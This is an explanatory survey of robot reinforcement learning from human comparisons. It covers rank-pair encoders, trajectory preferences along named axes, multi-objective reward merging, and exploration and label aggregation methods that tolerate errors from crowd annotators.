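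The correlations ranged from 0.51 for the purple block's x position to 0.75 for the red block's, with an average of about 0.65 over all ten coordinates. Lee and colleagues call this "sufficiently high" and suggest that the method may be useful for real robots. The result shows that an encoder can learn positions from a person's comparisons, despite hidden blocks and changing light, but not whether a correlation of 0.65 is enough to train a policy. In the simulated three-object task, an encoder with correlations of about 0.7 did not give the method an advantage over SkewFit.

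The researchers left training on a real robot for future work. They also note that their method uses labels only before the policy starts training. If the robot later produces scenes unlike the labelled images, such as an object knocked into an unusual position, the frozen encoder may misread them, which would make the reward wrong. They suggest collecting more labels during training.

### Similar methods with other labels

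There appears to be no published replication of these experiments. The closest later work is *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Representation for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, You and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a method called DR-GRL and does not cite Lee and colleagues. Its task is to push a cup to a goal position. Its labels indicate which attributes two images share, such as the cup's colour, rather than which image has more of a given property.

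During training, the network encodes two images of cups that share a colour, swaps the colour parts of the two encodings and rebuilds both images. The rebuilt images match the originals if the colour part contains only colour, but differ if it also contains shape, in which case training corrects the encoder. The position part consists of just two numbers, which the network uses to shift a picture of the cup across the image. As in weakly-supervised control, the reward is the negative distance to the goal in these two coordinates, and the program draws practice goals uniformly.

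In simulation, Qian and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the cup ended within 1 cm of the goal. DR-GRL succeeded in 85% of attempts, compared with 16% for RIG and 89% for a policy that received the cup's true coordinates. With cups of new shapes and colours, DR-GRL still succeeded in 84%.

Removing the swaps between images that share an attribute reduced success to 21%. Removing the shifting step, along with the uniform relabelling that depends on it, reduced success to 19%, whereas removing only the relabelling left it at 75%. The method therefore needs both the labels and a built-in assumption that moving the cup shifts its picture.

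Qian and colleagues also used a real arm. They trained the encoder on 90 photographs, matched the encoder's position coordinates to the simulated ones and ran the simulation-trained policy without further training. The policy succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts with familiar cups (73%) and 21 of 30 with new ones (70%). This is better evidence for real robots than the Franka photographs, but all the reinforcement learning took place in simulation, and the scene contained only one object. Qian and colleagues describe scenes with several objects as unsolved, and weakly-supervised control had its largest advantage in such scenes.

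Chen, Nam and colleagues (2020), a group that included weakly-supervised control co-author Chelsea Finn, tested exploration on a real robot in *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. They mention labels for factors of variation as an earlier option, but they asked people for example images of interesting states instead. Users then don't have to name any factors, but their images have to show the kind of scene that matters. For a Franka arm at a desk, the researchers supplied 50 images of the arm at a small open drawer. Classifiers learned to tell these images from the robot's own experience, and the robot chose actions that it predicted would lead to scenes like those in the images. It interacted with the drawer about ten times as often as a robot that explored wherever its predictions were uncertain. This result comes from a single run of 1,000 attempts,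 and the method was not compared with rank pairs.

*Feature traces* are closer to rank pairs. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a person gives the robot a sequence of states in which one property steadily decreases, such as closeness to a laptop. A trace of ten states contains 45 ordered pairs. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends this to teaching a whole reward. The person first teaches each property separately, then gives demonstrations from which the robot learns how to combine them. The demonstrations are needed because a rank pair doesn't indicate whether more of a property is better.

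### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent robot-learning research still tries to separate factors, but mostly without asking people to compare images. *SLAC* (2025), a method for reinforcement learning on real robots, first uses simulation to train a set of abstract actions that each affect one factor of the state, such as the robot's position. The separation comes from the training objective, which penalises an action for carrying information about the other factors. *GDLAM* (2026) represents robot actions with a code divided into four groups, which it learns without labels for individual factors. It uses the true actions only afterwards, to measure how well the groups have separated.

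Other recent methods use a different kind of supervision. *PhaseLoRA* (2026) uses recorded motor commands to compute weak labels for how fine the robot's control is and how abruptly it changes. People don't have to provide these labels, but the method works only for properties that appear in the commands, which excludes properties such as a door's angle. *IGRD* (2026) uses written task instructions and annotations of intent to separate relevant motion from the rest of the scene.

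Separating groups of factors is a less ambitious aim than separating individual ones. *Disentangled Object-Centric Image Representation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates the robot from its surroundings and reports much better learning in scenes with several objects. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) looks for the block of variables that an intervention changes. In a simulated robot, it still recovers much of the information about that block when its theoretical assumptions fail. A robot could use such a block to locate its own arm, but a user who wants to set a goal for the door alone needs a finer division.

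The user's list of factors has proved harder to do without. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), which is not about robots, assumes known factors, like most earlier methods, and leaves their automatic discovery to future work. *TransMASK* (2026) partly avoids the need for a list by learning from demonstrations which parts of the state affect the expert's actions and ignoring the others. But it requires demonstrations instead of easily collected comparisons, and its formulation assumes that the state already separates relevant from irrelevant parts.

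## Preferences between trajectories, overall and along named axes

A rank pair doesn't show which value of a property the robot should aim for. A trajectory preference addresses this directly, because the annotator picks the better of two clips. Annotators usually give one overall verdict on each pair. Freeform Preference Learning, introduced in June 2026, has them give a separate verdict on each preference axis, which is a named quality such as speed or care.

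### From a choice between clips to a policy

Christiano and colleagues gave the overall method its modern form in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. The policy and the reward model start untrained and improve together:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the program records what happens.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the recordings.
3. An annotator watches each pair and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
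4. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to increase the reward model's output, and the loop repeats.

The reward model makes this affordable, since people comment on less than 1% of what the robot does.

To choose the pairs in step 2, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers. The program then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

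Repeating the loop matters more. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced very long rallies. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that the early clips did not contain, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. For the robot tasks, annotators therefore provided a quarter of the labels before training began and the rest at a gradually falling rate.

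### What 700 labels achieved in 2017

The robot experiments covered eight tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, such as hopping, walking and balancing a pendulum. People answered 700 questions per task, which takes 35 to 58 minutes at three to five seconds each. For comparison, the researchers also trained policies on the true reward and on answers from a synthetic labeller, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

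With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Human answers were typically only slightly less effective than synthetic ones, and at worst about half as efficient. The human results are weaker evidence because each comes from a single run, while the others average five. One of the researchers gave the answers in two tasks. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour nobody had written a reward for, using 900 answers that the researchers gave in under an hour.

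People clearly beat the synthetic labeller on one task, Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to move to the right. The true reward includes a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues found the bonus less useful than the human answers. They told annotators to prefer whichever robot was standing upright, and to compare speed only if both or neither were. This apparently guided the robot better as it learned to walk.

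The annotators were following a different rule from the formula, one the researchers had written, so they did not necessarily notice something the formula had missed. For two other robots, the Hopper and the Walker, the instructions reversed the priorities, putting movement to the right first and using height to break ties. In each case, the researchers had to decide how to trade off posture against progress before the annotators saw any clips.

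### One verdict for several considerations

Most instructions are less explicit, so annotators have to decide for themselves how to weigh the criteria. Suppose a robot sets a table twice. Run A takes 30 seconds and drops the plate the last few centimetres. Run B takes 90 seconds and puts the plate down gently. Ten annotators split evenly on which run is better overall, but they all agree on which was faster and which was gentler.

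| Question | Chose A | Chose B | Learned score of A minus B | Loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which run is better overall? | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Which run is faster? | 10 | 0 | +3 | 0.05 |
| Which run is more careful? | 0 | 10 | −3 | 0.05 |

If annotators split evenly over whether a faster run or a more careful one is better overall, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives both runs the same score. The model would learn the same from two identical runs. A single annotator's label would look clear, but it would depend on whether the annotator thought of speed or care first, and a similar pair could get the opposite label.

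The gap of 3 on the narrower questions is only an illustration, because unanimous answers put no limit on its size. These answers also favour a run that is both fast and careful, even though nobody has recorded one yet. Overall labels would favour such a run too if other pairs had shown that speed and care both count, but the overall labels for this pair don't help show that.

### How Freeform Preference Learning works

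*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects preferences along named axes and keeps them separate through to the policy. Annotators watch two complete runs side by side and, on each axis, mark one run as better or both as equivalent.

The axes can be fixed beforehand, or annotators can type in their own. In a toast-plating task, annotators chose the axes and gave about 1,480 answers on 295 pairs of runs, under 41 labels that included synonyms such as "fast" and "speed". For the other three real tasks, the paper's section on data collection says that the researchers set the axes in advance. The paper contradicts this for one of them, folding shorts, where it says elsewhere that annotators wrote the axes themselves and moved on from whether each fold happened to wrinkles and alignment as the robot improved.

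One reward model handles every axis. It is a pretrained vision-language model that receives the camera images of a run together with a question such as "What is the score for speed?" After each time step it outputs a number g, based on the images so far. The score of run τ on axis l is the sum of these numbers:

r(τ | l) = g(o₁, l) + g(o₁…o₂, l) + … + g(o₁…o_T, l)

where o₁ to o_T are the observations. Because the axis is part of the input text, the model can learn to treat "fast" and "speed" alike, which separate networks for separate axes could not do. For a pair of runs τ₁ and τ₂ with answers on several axes, the loss is

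Loss (reward model) = −Σₖ log σ[(2yₖ − 1)·(r(τ₁ | lₖ) − r(τ₂ | lₖ))]

averaged over the pairs. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and yₖ is 1 if the annotator preferred τ₁ on axis lₖ and 0 if the annotator preferred τ₂. The factor 2yₖ − 1 is therefore +1 or −1 and puts the preferred run first. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to each axis separately. The program discards answers of "equivalent".

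The policy does not maximise these scores in the usual way. It learns to imitate recorded runs, with the scores of each run as an extra input:

Loss (policy) = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, l₁, r(τ | l₁), …, l_K, r(τ | l_K))

averaged over the runs, where π is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action aₜ in state sₜ. A careless run is useful training data, because it shows the policy what a low score for care looks like. At test time, the user asks for high scores. In the table-setting example, run A might enter training with +1 for speed and −1 for care, run B with −1 and +1, and the user would then request +1 for both.

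The program first rescales the scores on each axis to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then writes them into the policy's text instruction. On the real robot, the policy is a fine-tuned version of π₀.₅, an openly available vision-language-action model. This type of model is a pretrained network that turns images and instructions into robot movements.

The whole procedure is again a loop:

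1. Start with a set of recorded runs, usually demonstrations of mixed quality.
2. Have annotators compare pairs of runs along several axes.
3. Train the reward model on all the answers so far.
4. Choose a set of axes that covers the answers, without synonyms.
5. Score every run on these axes and train the policy.
6. Let the policy attempt the task, add its attempts to the recorded runs, and return to step 2.

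### Results on six tasks

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a Franka arm with four tasks: setting a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery; moving toast to a plate with a spatula; folding shorts three times; and putting a cube into a requested bowl. The table lists success rates for the method and two alternatives. The first is a policy conditioned on a single score from overall preferences. Annotators gave about as many answers for this score as for the named axes, except on the shorts task, where that would have taken too long. The second, filtered imitation, copies the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

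| Task | Pairs compared | Axes | Named axes | Overall preference | Filtered imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 325 | 5 | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Plate toast | 295 | 5 | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 10 | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Cube into requested bowl | 250 | 3 | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | | | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The paper reports a gain of 38 percentage points, from 37% with filtered imitation to 75%. This figure covers only the real tasks, although the abstract attributes it to all six tasks. Compared with overall preferences, the gain is 41 points.

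Both averages make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they include the cube task. Only the policy with named axes had an input for the requested bowl. A policy without that input should succeed about a third of the time, and plain imitation scored 33%. Without this task, the averages are 73% for named axes, 39% for overall preferences and 40% for filtered imitation, still a large difference. However, each figure comes from about 20 attempts, and for folding shorts the uncertainty is too large to be confident that named axes did better.

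The toast task is the clearest example of why overall verdicts fail. In one run the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators who have to pick the better run will not choose consistently.

The first simulated task is to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. Preferences along named axes reached 84% with 70 pairs and five axes, and overall preferences reached 79% with 350 answers. The standard errors are 9 and 6 points, so the two results are not clearly different. The two methods trained on success labels reached only 9% and 17%, since few of the recorded runs were complete successes. Most of the benefit on this task therefore came from using preferences of either kind instead of success labels.

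In this task, the researchers averaged the multi-axis reward model's scores and trained a policy to imitate high-scoring runs more strongly. It succeeded in only 18% of attempts. Averaging is probably not the main cause, because the policy trained on overall preferences also used a single number and reached 79%. But the first policy used its score as a weight on each run, while the second used its score as an input. A fair test of merging the axes would give the policy their average score as an input, and the paper does not report one.

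### Fast on the left, slow on the right

In the other simulated task, the robot has to quickly place a nut on the right-hand of two pegs. The 200 demonstrations include fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right, so a policy that merely copies them has no example of the behaviour the user wants. Annotators, real or simulated, compared 100 pairs by speed and by peg.

When asked for high scores on both axes, the policy with named axes placed the nut on the right peg in every attempt and took 253 steps on average, faster than any right-peg demonstration. The two policies trained on overall preferences succeeded in 89% and 95% of attempts but needed more than 390 steps. The policy with named axes had evidently learned how to move faster from the left-peg demonstrations and applied this to the right peg.

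When asked for the left peg, the same policy again succeeded every time, in 242 steps. The policies trained on overall preferences could also be steered towards the left peg and reached it in 96–97% of attempts, presumably because they had learned to associate a low overall score with that peg. However, they took about 380 steps, and the user could not control speed separately because there was only one number to set. These detailed results only partly support Torne and colleagues' claim that the other methods cannot be steered this way at test time.

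On the real arm, the user steers the policy by requesting a high score for one bowl and low scores for the others. This put the cube in the right place 81% of the time. The user still has to pick target scores that the policy can achieve, and adding an axis requires retraining. The researchers list both as limitations, along with the cost of collecting human answers.

The peg test is also an easy case for combining behaviours, because it has only two axes and the policy receives exact positions instead of images. The reward model in the simulated tasks has a separate output for each axis and uses no language. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in a simulated household benchmark. They used π₀.₅, with preferences written as instructions and learned from demonstrations. After learning two preferences separately, the policy completed the task and satisfied both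 in 25% of attempts, compared with 58% under the conditions it had trained on.

Combinations of preferences that appear in the training data are much easier to follow. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, trained a policy on all four combinations of two release heights and two placement locations, and it followed both the requested height and location in 94% of attempts. Their main aim was to reuse named preferences on new tasks without new labels. A network trained to recognise styles such as "grasp low" on labelled tasks identified them in demonstrations of new tasks with 96% accuracy. A real arm trained on these automatic labels followed the requested style in 37 of 40 attempts, compared with 21 of 40 for a baseline without them. Like rank pairs, such labels describe a behaviour without implying that it is better.

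### Whether to merge the axes into one number

A robot that cannot be both as fast and as careful as its user would like needs a rule for trading speed against care. Merging the axes into a single reward fixes that rule before training, and standard algorithms can then maximise the reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defend this approach in general. According to *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), which disputes their view, they hold that a single reward can express weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and that methods built on it are more general than methods designed for several objectives.

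Preferences along separate axes can be combined into one reward without overall judgments of which trajectory is better. *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had a language model compare runs of a simulated four-legged robot separately on velocity, stability and smoothness, then added the three learned scores using hand-set weights, which were 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1 on flat ground. On four kinds of terrain, the resulting policies matched or outperformed policies trained on an expert's hand-written reward.

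Asking about each axis separately also made the language model more accurate. Judged against the expert's reward, it ranked 63% of pairs correctly when asked for an overall verdict. When a single prompt asked for a verdict on each of the three axes, it was right on 67% of pairs for velocity, 67% for stability and 98% for smoothness. Using a separate prompt for each axis, with repeated queries, raised accuracy to 88% for velocity and 76% for stability.

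These results support asking about each axis separately and then adding the answers with explicit weights, at least where the weights are easy to choose. Chen and colleagues found that the exact weights mattered little as long as velocity and stability had larger weights than smoothness. But someone had to know that ordering, and Chen and colleagues raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 for stairs and obstacles. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that weights are hard to pick because objectives often have different units and scales.

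Scores learned from preferences are also hard to add across axes, because the gap between two scores reflects how often people agree. If annotators always agree about speed but often disagree about care, the speed scores will spread further apart and dominate a plain sum. Rescaling gives both axes the same spread, but does not make them equally important to the user.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that some preferences cannot be expressed as a sum of rewards. For example, someone may not mind how long the robot takes as long as it finishes within two minutes, and no fixed penalty per second captures that. The guide adds that a system with separate objectives can switch to another policy when its user's priorities change. Torne and colleagues also argue that a sum is more open to reward hacking, but their experiments do not isolate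 this effect.

Overall preferences also combine the axes, but with weights that nobody sees. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators judge by different criteria and the data do not record which, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others. Suppose 60% of annotators judge only by speed and 40% only by care. A run that breaks a plate then beats a run that takes two seconds longer and breaks nothing, 60 to 40. The learned score ranks the run that broke the plate higher, however valuable the plate was, because each label records which run the annotator preferred but not how strongly.

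Overall methods may also throw away the answers that reveal a conflict. Christiano and colleagues left every "can't tell" out of the training data. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that this answer is informative if it means that each run is better in some respect. They allow four answers: the first run, the second, equal, or incomparable. Their model gives each run a separate value for each of d objectives. If δ is the list of differences between the two runs, the four answers get these scores:

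- first run: (sum of δ)/2
- second run: −(sum of δ)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ·√d·(standard deviation of δ) + β

The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With two objectives, speed and care, and α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model gives "first run" a probability of 73% if the first run is better by 2 on both. If the first run is better by 2 on speed and worse by 2 on care, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 82%. In the second case, the Bradley-Terry model would give each run a probability of 50%, as it does for two equal runs.

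Learning from this extra information has two drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in such cases has a convex loss, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. The learned values also identify a set of policies rather than a single best one, and no policy in that set can improve on one objective without doing worse on another.

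Ratings on separate axes can miss interactions between them that an overall preference would capture. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), which concerns assistive robots for people with paralysis, gives the example of a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it is startling. A policy that aims for the highest score on each axis would produce that robot. An overall comparison between complete runs could reveal the problem, as could an axis for how startling the robot is, if an annotator thought to add it.

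Keeping the axes separate still leaves a decision to make when they conflict. In the tests by Li and colleagues, giving the policy two incompatible preferences lowered task success from 73% to 66% and the preference score from 63% to 48%, even though satisfying either preference earned full credit. The policy did not consistently favor either one. With Freeform Preference Learning, the user makes this decision by choosing the target scores, and can change it without retraining the robot.

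## Learning from crowds of untrained annotators

Untrained annotators can answer most comparison questions over the internet, so the labels are cheap, but some of the answers will be wrong. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, cite an earlier study in which people got between 12% and 37% of preference questions wrong.

Researchers deal with these errors in two ways. Human Guided Exploration (HuGE) uses the labels only to choose where the robot explores, so a wrong label cannot directly reward the wrong behaviour. Other methods train a reward model on the labels, but first combine several people's answers or estimate how reliable each person is.

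### Using labels only to guide exploration

Torne and colleagues introduced the HuGE method in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*. The user supplies a goal state, such as an open door. Annotators see the goal and two states the robot has reached, then pick the state closer to the goal or answer "I don't know".

A network called the goal selector learns a closeness score f(s, g) for each state s and goal g. It trains on the Bradley-Terry loss, which for one comparison is

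Loss = −log( exp(f(s₁, g)) / [exp(f(s₁, g)) + exp(f(s₂, g))] )

Here s₁ is the state that the annotator picked and s₂ is the other one, so a higher score means closer. The robot then picks a state to return to, called a breadcrumb, with probability

p(s | g) = exp(α·f(s, g)) / Σ exp(α·f(s′, g))

where the sum covers all the states reached so far.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* prints this last formula with −α in place of α. The minus sign would be correct if states closer to the goal had lower scores, as the paper's text says they do, but the printed loss gives them higher scores. Combining the two printed formulas would send the robot back to the states farthest from the goal.

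The number α sets how heavily the robot relies on the goal selector's scores. Torne and colleagues call it a temperature, although temperature usually means 1/α. Suppose the robot has reached three states: an untouched door handle with score 0, a turned handle with score 1, and a door ajar with score 2.

| α | Untouched handle | Turned handle | Door ajar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
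| 1 | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% |

Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a breadcrumb with the formula above.
2. Run the policy with the breadcrumb as its goal until it arrives, gets stuck or runs out of time.
3. Take random actions for a fixed number of steps, which may lead somewhere new.
4. Relabel the recorded steps with states that the robot reached later in the attempt, and train the policy on them.
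5. Occasionally collect new comparisons and retrain the goal selector.

In step 4, the policy learns by imitating the robot's own actions:

Loss (policy) = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, goal = a state reached after step t)

If the robot turned the handle and the door ended up open, the policy learns to turn the handle when its goal is an open door. The loss used to train the policy contains no human labels, so an annotator's wrong comparison can affect the policy only by changing which data the robot collects.

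Marcel Torne told MIT News that the researchers avoided using the feedback as a reward because "the agent would take the reward function too seriously". If a crowd's errors give a useless state a high score, a robot that maximises the score will go there and stay. With HuGE, the robot goes there, explores, finds nothing and eventually tries another state.

### Do wrong labels only slow the robot down?

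Torne and colleagues claim that incorrect or missing labels make exploration less efficient, but that the policy still converges to the best solution. They support this with an argument and simulations but do not prove it.

The simulations used Four Rooms, a navigation task in which a robot, modeled as a point, moves through four connected rooms to a goal about 1.6 units away. A program compared states by their distance to the goal, with random noise added to the distances. More noise slowed learning, but the robot still learned to reach the goal. With noise of size 1, the goal selector's scores peaked in three places, only one of which was the goal. The robot explored all three and learned to reach each one.

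The robot also learned, but more slowly, when the program answered only if one state was closer to the goal than the other by at least 0.5 units, roughly the distance between neighbouring rooms. In another test, the researchers stopped training the goal selector when the robot had reached only the second room, and the robot still found the goal.

The claim assumes, among other things, that random exploration can make up for bad guidance in a reasonable time. This is realistic in Four Rooms, which has two coordinates and nine possible actions, but Torne and colleagues themselves describe undirected exploration as intractable in large state spaces. In a task such as stacking blocks in a fixed order, bad guidance could prevent the robot from ever succeeding instead of only slowing it down.

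The errors also have to be mostly random. Noise on the distances mainly flips comparisons between states that are almost equally close to the goal, and these flips tend to cancel out. But if annotators consistently prefer a dead end, the goal selector might score it 5 points above the state that leads to the goal. At α = 1, the robot would then return to the dead end 148 times as often as to that state, which is worse than having no labels. The noise tests did not cover consistent errors of this kind.

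Finally, imitating relabelled attempts has to produce a good policy. The policy copies whatever actions led to a state, including detours. Labels do not change the goal, but they influence which routes the robot explores, and so can influence which route it learns. The policy can therefore be called "unbiased" only if exploration eventually covers the better routes too.

### Comparison with a learned reward

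Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with Christiano and colleagues' method of learning a reward from comparisons. The labels in this test came from a program that applied a simple hand-written reward for each task. The researchers also trained a policy directly on that reward, and another with hindsight relabelling but no guidance. The table shows the average final distance to the goal over four runs. The units differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

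| Simulated task | HuGE | Reward learned from comparisons | Hand-written reward itself | Relabelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Pushing a puck past walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.72 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Bandu (building a small castle) | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

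HuGE clearly beat the learned reward on every task, but the learned reward did not always fail because it was learned from labels. In the last four tasks, the hand-written reward did about as badly as the reward learned from comparisons. Perfect labels would not have helped there, because the robot could not solve those tasks even with the hand-written reward that the labels were based on. The two navigation tasks were the only ones where the hand-written reward worked well and the learned reward failed.

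HuGE failed on every task without the guidance, as the column for relabelling alone shows. In Four Rooms, using a learned goal selector took 40–59% fewer labels than sending the robot straight to states that people picked, because the selector can score states that nobody has judged.

### The crowd trial and the real robot

The crowd trial used the simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. The 109 annotators lived in 13 countries and were unpaid acquaintances of the project's collaborators. They gave 2,678 labels, about 25 each, and spent about two minutes on average. They read instructions listing the three steps and watched a video of a successful attempt, so they started with the same idea of the task.

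The robot did better with the crowd's labels than with the program's. Torne and colleagues suggest this was because people's answers contained more information than the simple formula. The robot also did better with the crowd's labels than with 1,670 labels from four annotators. The researchers reasonably conclude that a wider variety of annotators does no harm, but the crowd gave 60% more labels, so the result does not show that variety helps. They also do not report how many of the crowd's answers were wrong, so it is unclear how much human error HuGE can tolerate.

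In their tests on real hardware, Torne and colleagues used a single annotator for each of two tasks rather than a crowd. The robot was a LoCoBot, a small mobile robot with an arm. For picking up and placing an object, the annotator gave about 130 labels, and training took 20 hours according to the main text and about 30 according to the appendix. For drawing the letter U, the annotator gave 150 labels over six hours.

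The robot learned both tasks from 64-by-64-pixel camera images, with help from five imperfect demonstrations and a mechanism that reset the scene after each attempt. The policy first imitated the demonstrations. These also trained the goal selector, with later moments in each demonstration counting as closer to the goal. The reset mechanism pulled the objects back to their corners or erased the drawing board.

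### GEAR: training without manual resets

HuGE requires every attempt to start from the same place, so on a real robot somebody has to reset the scene or build a device that does. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne et al., 2023) removes this requirement with a system called GEAR. Its policy alternates between two goals, the target and the starting state, so each attempt ends roughly where the next one begins.

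A robot that has just pushed a bowl into a corner may be unable to reach a state that was easy to reach from the start. GEAR therefore trains a second network to estimate how often the robot's data contain a path from the current state to each candidate breadcrumb. It discards candidates whose estimates fall below a threshold and samples from the rest according to the annotators' comparisons. If no candidates are left, the robot moves at random.

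GEAR's network estimates distance instead of closeness, so lower estimates are better. The signs in its printed formulas are consistent, although one term of the loss is missing its logarithm. In simulations without resets, GEAR outperformed HuGE, which often sent the robot towards states it could not reach.

Balsells and colleagues tested GEAR on two real robots with paid annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks:

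| Task | Labels | Annotators | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wheeled TurtleBot drives between opposite corners of a furnished room | 453 | 40 | 8 hours |
| A Franka arm pushes a bowl between two corners of an enclosure | 200 | 22 | 1 hour |

Both robots learned to reach their goals, with some help. Each began with about ten demonstrations by a person operating the robot remotely, and someone nudged the bowl when it got stuck in a corner, about once every 30 minutes. The robots also received positions from a camera system instead of learning from images.

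Balsells and colleagues screened these untrained annotators, accepting only workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which requires a good record on earlier jobs. In a simulated experiment, each set of 12 questions included four with known answers, and the researchers rejected anyone who got more than one wrong or answered "I don't know" more than once. The 66 people who remained, out of 78, trained the robot about as well as a group of 29 experts, a single expert or a single non-expert did. A screened crowd can therefore replace an expert for simple navigation questions, but this result doesn't show that an unscreened crowd could.

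### Combining answers by majority vote

HuGE and GEAR use each answer separately. Correcting the labels before training matters more when a method trains a reward on them, and the simplest way is to ask several people the same question and take the majority's answer.

Suppose each annotator is right with probability p = 0.8, and their errors are independent. A vote among three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

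p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Three annotators are therefore right about 90% of the time. For five, the sum has three terms, for five, four and three correct answers:

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 = 0.942

Suppose annotators answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. A majority vote among five of them is right about 94% of the time. Voting helps only if annotators do better than chance. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right only 35% of the time.

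Voting also reduces the number of pairs a researcher can label. With 300 answers, a researcher can label 300 pairs at 80% accuracy, or 100 pairs at 90% by collecting three votes on each. More pairs may be the better choice, because a network trained on many similar pairs averages out random errors. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the better clip still scores higher when 20% of the answers on similar pairs are wrong, although the gap between the scores shrinks.

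### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Suppose one person is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. The majority is right only 82% of the time, so ignoring the other two would be better. The best weight for an annotator with accuracy p is log[p/(1 − p)]. This gives the careful annotator a weight of 2.94 and the others 0.41 each, so the careful annotator's label always decides the result.

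Nobody knows these accuracies in advance, but patterns of agreement reveal them. Let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If two people make independent errors, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree is the product of their values of a. Suppose three annotators answer many of the same questions, with these results:

- Ana and Ben agree on 74% and disagree on 26%, a difference of 0.48.
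- Ana and Carl agree on 58% and disagree on 42%, a difference of 0.16.
- Ben and Carl agree on 56% and disagree on 44%, a difference of 0.12.

Then Ana's a² is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, so her a is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 60% for Carl, without knowing any of the correct answers.

Ana, Ben and Carl could instead be right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, because 0.64 is also the square of −0.8. The answers alone cannot rule this out, so every method of this kind has to assume that most annotators are better than chance.

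In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) trace the practice of estimating annotators' reliability without known answers to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. That method alternates between estimating the correct answers and each person's error rates. Erskine and colleagues estimate trainers' reliability while a policy is learning, but they tested this with simulated trainers on games and blood glucose control, not on robots.

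Crowd-PrefRL applies the idea to simulated robots. It records each answer as +1 or −1 and computes a covariance matrix, which measures how each pair of annotators' answers vary together. The matrix's leading eigenvector is the single pattern that best explains these agreements, and each annotator's entry in it becomes that person's weight in the vote. Crowd-PrefRL then trains a reward model on the combined labels.

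Chhan and colleagues compared weighted and majority voting on 300 simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 annotators, most of whom were wrong 15–40% of the time. The weighted vote was more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. Its advantage was larger when annotators differed more in accuracy. In nearly all cases, it was also more accurate than the best individual.

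They then trained policies for three simulated walking and running robots with a crowd of 15. In a crowd where weighting improved label accuracy by about 4 points, it also led to higher returns on all three robots. Better labels early on improve the reward model, which improves the behaviour that the crowd judges next. The returns are averages that exclude the two best and two worst of ten runs. The method also required every annotator to answer every question, so a project with 700 questions would need 10,500 answers from a crowd of this size.

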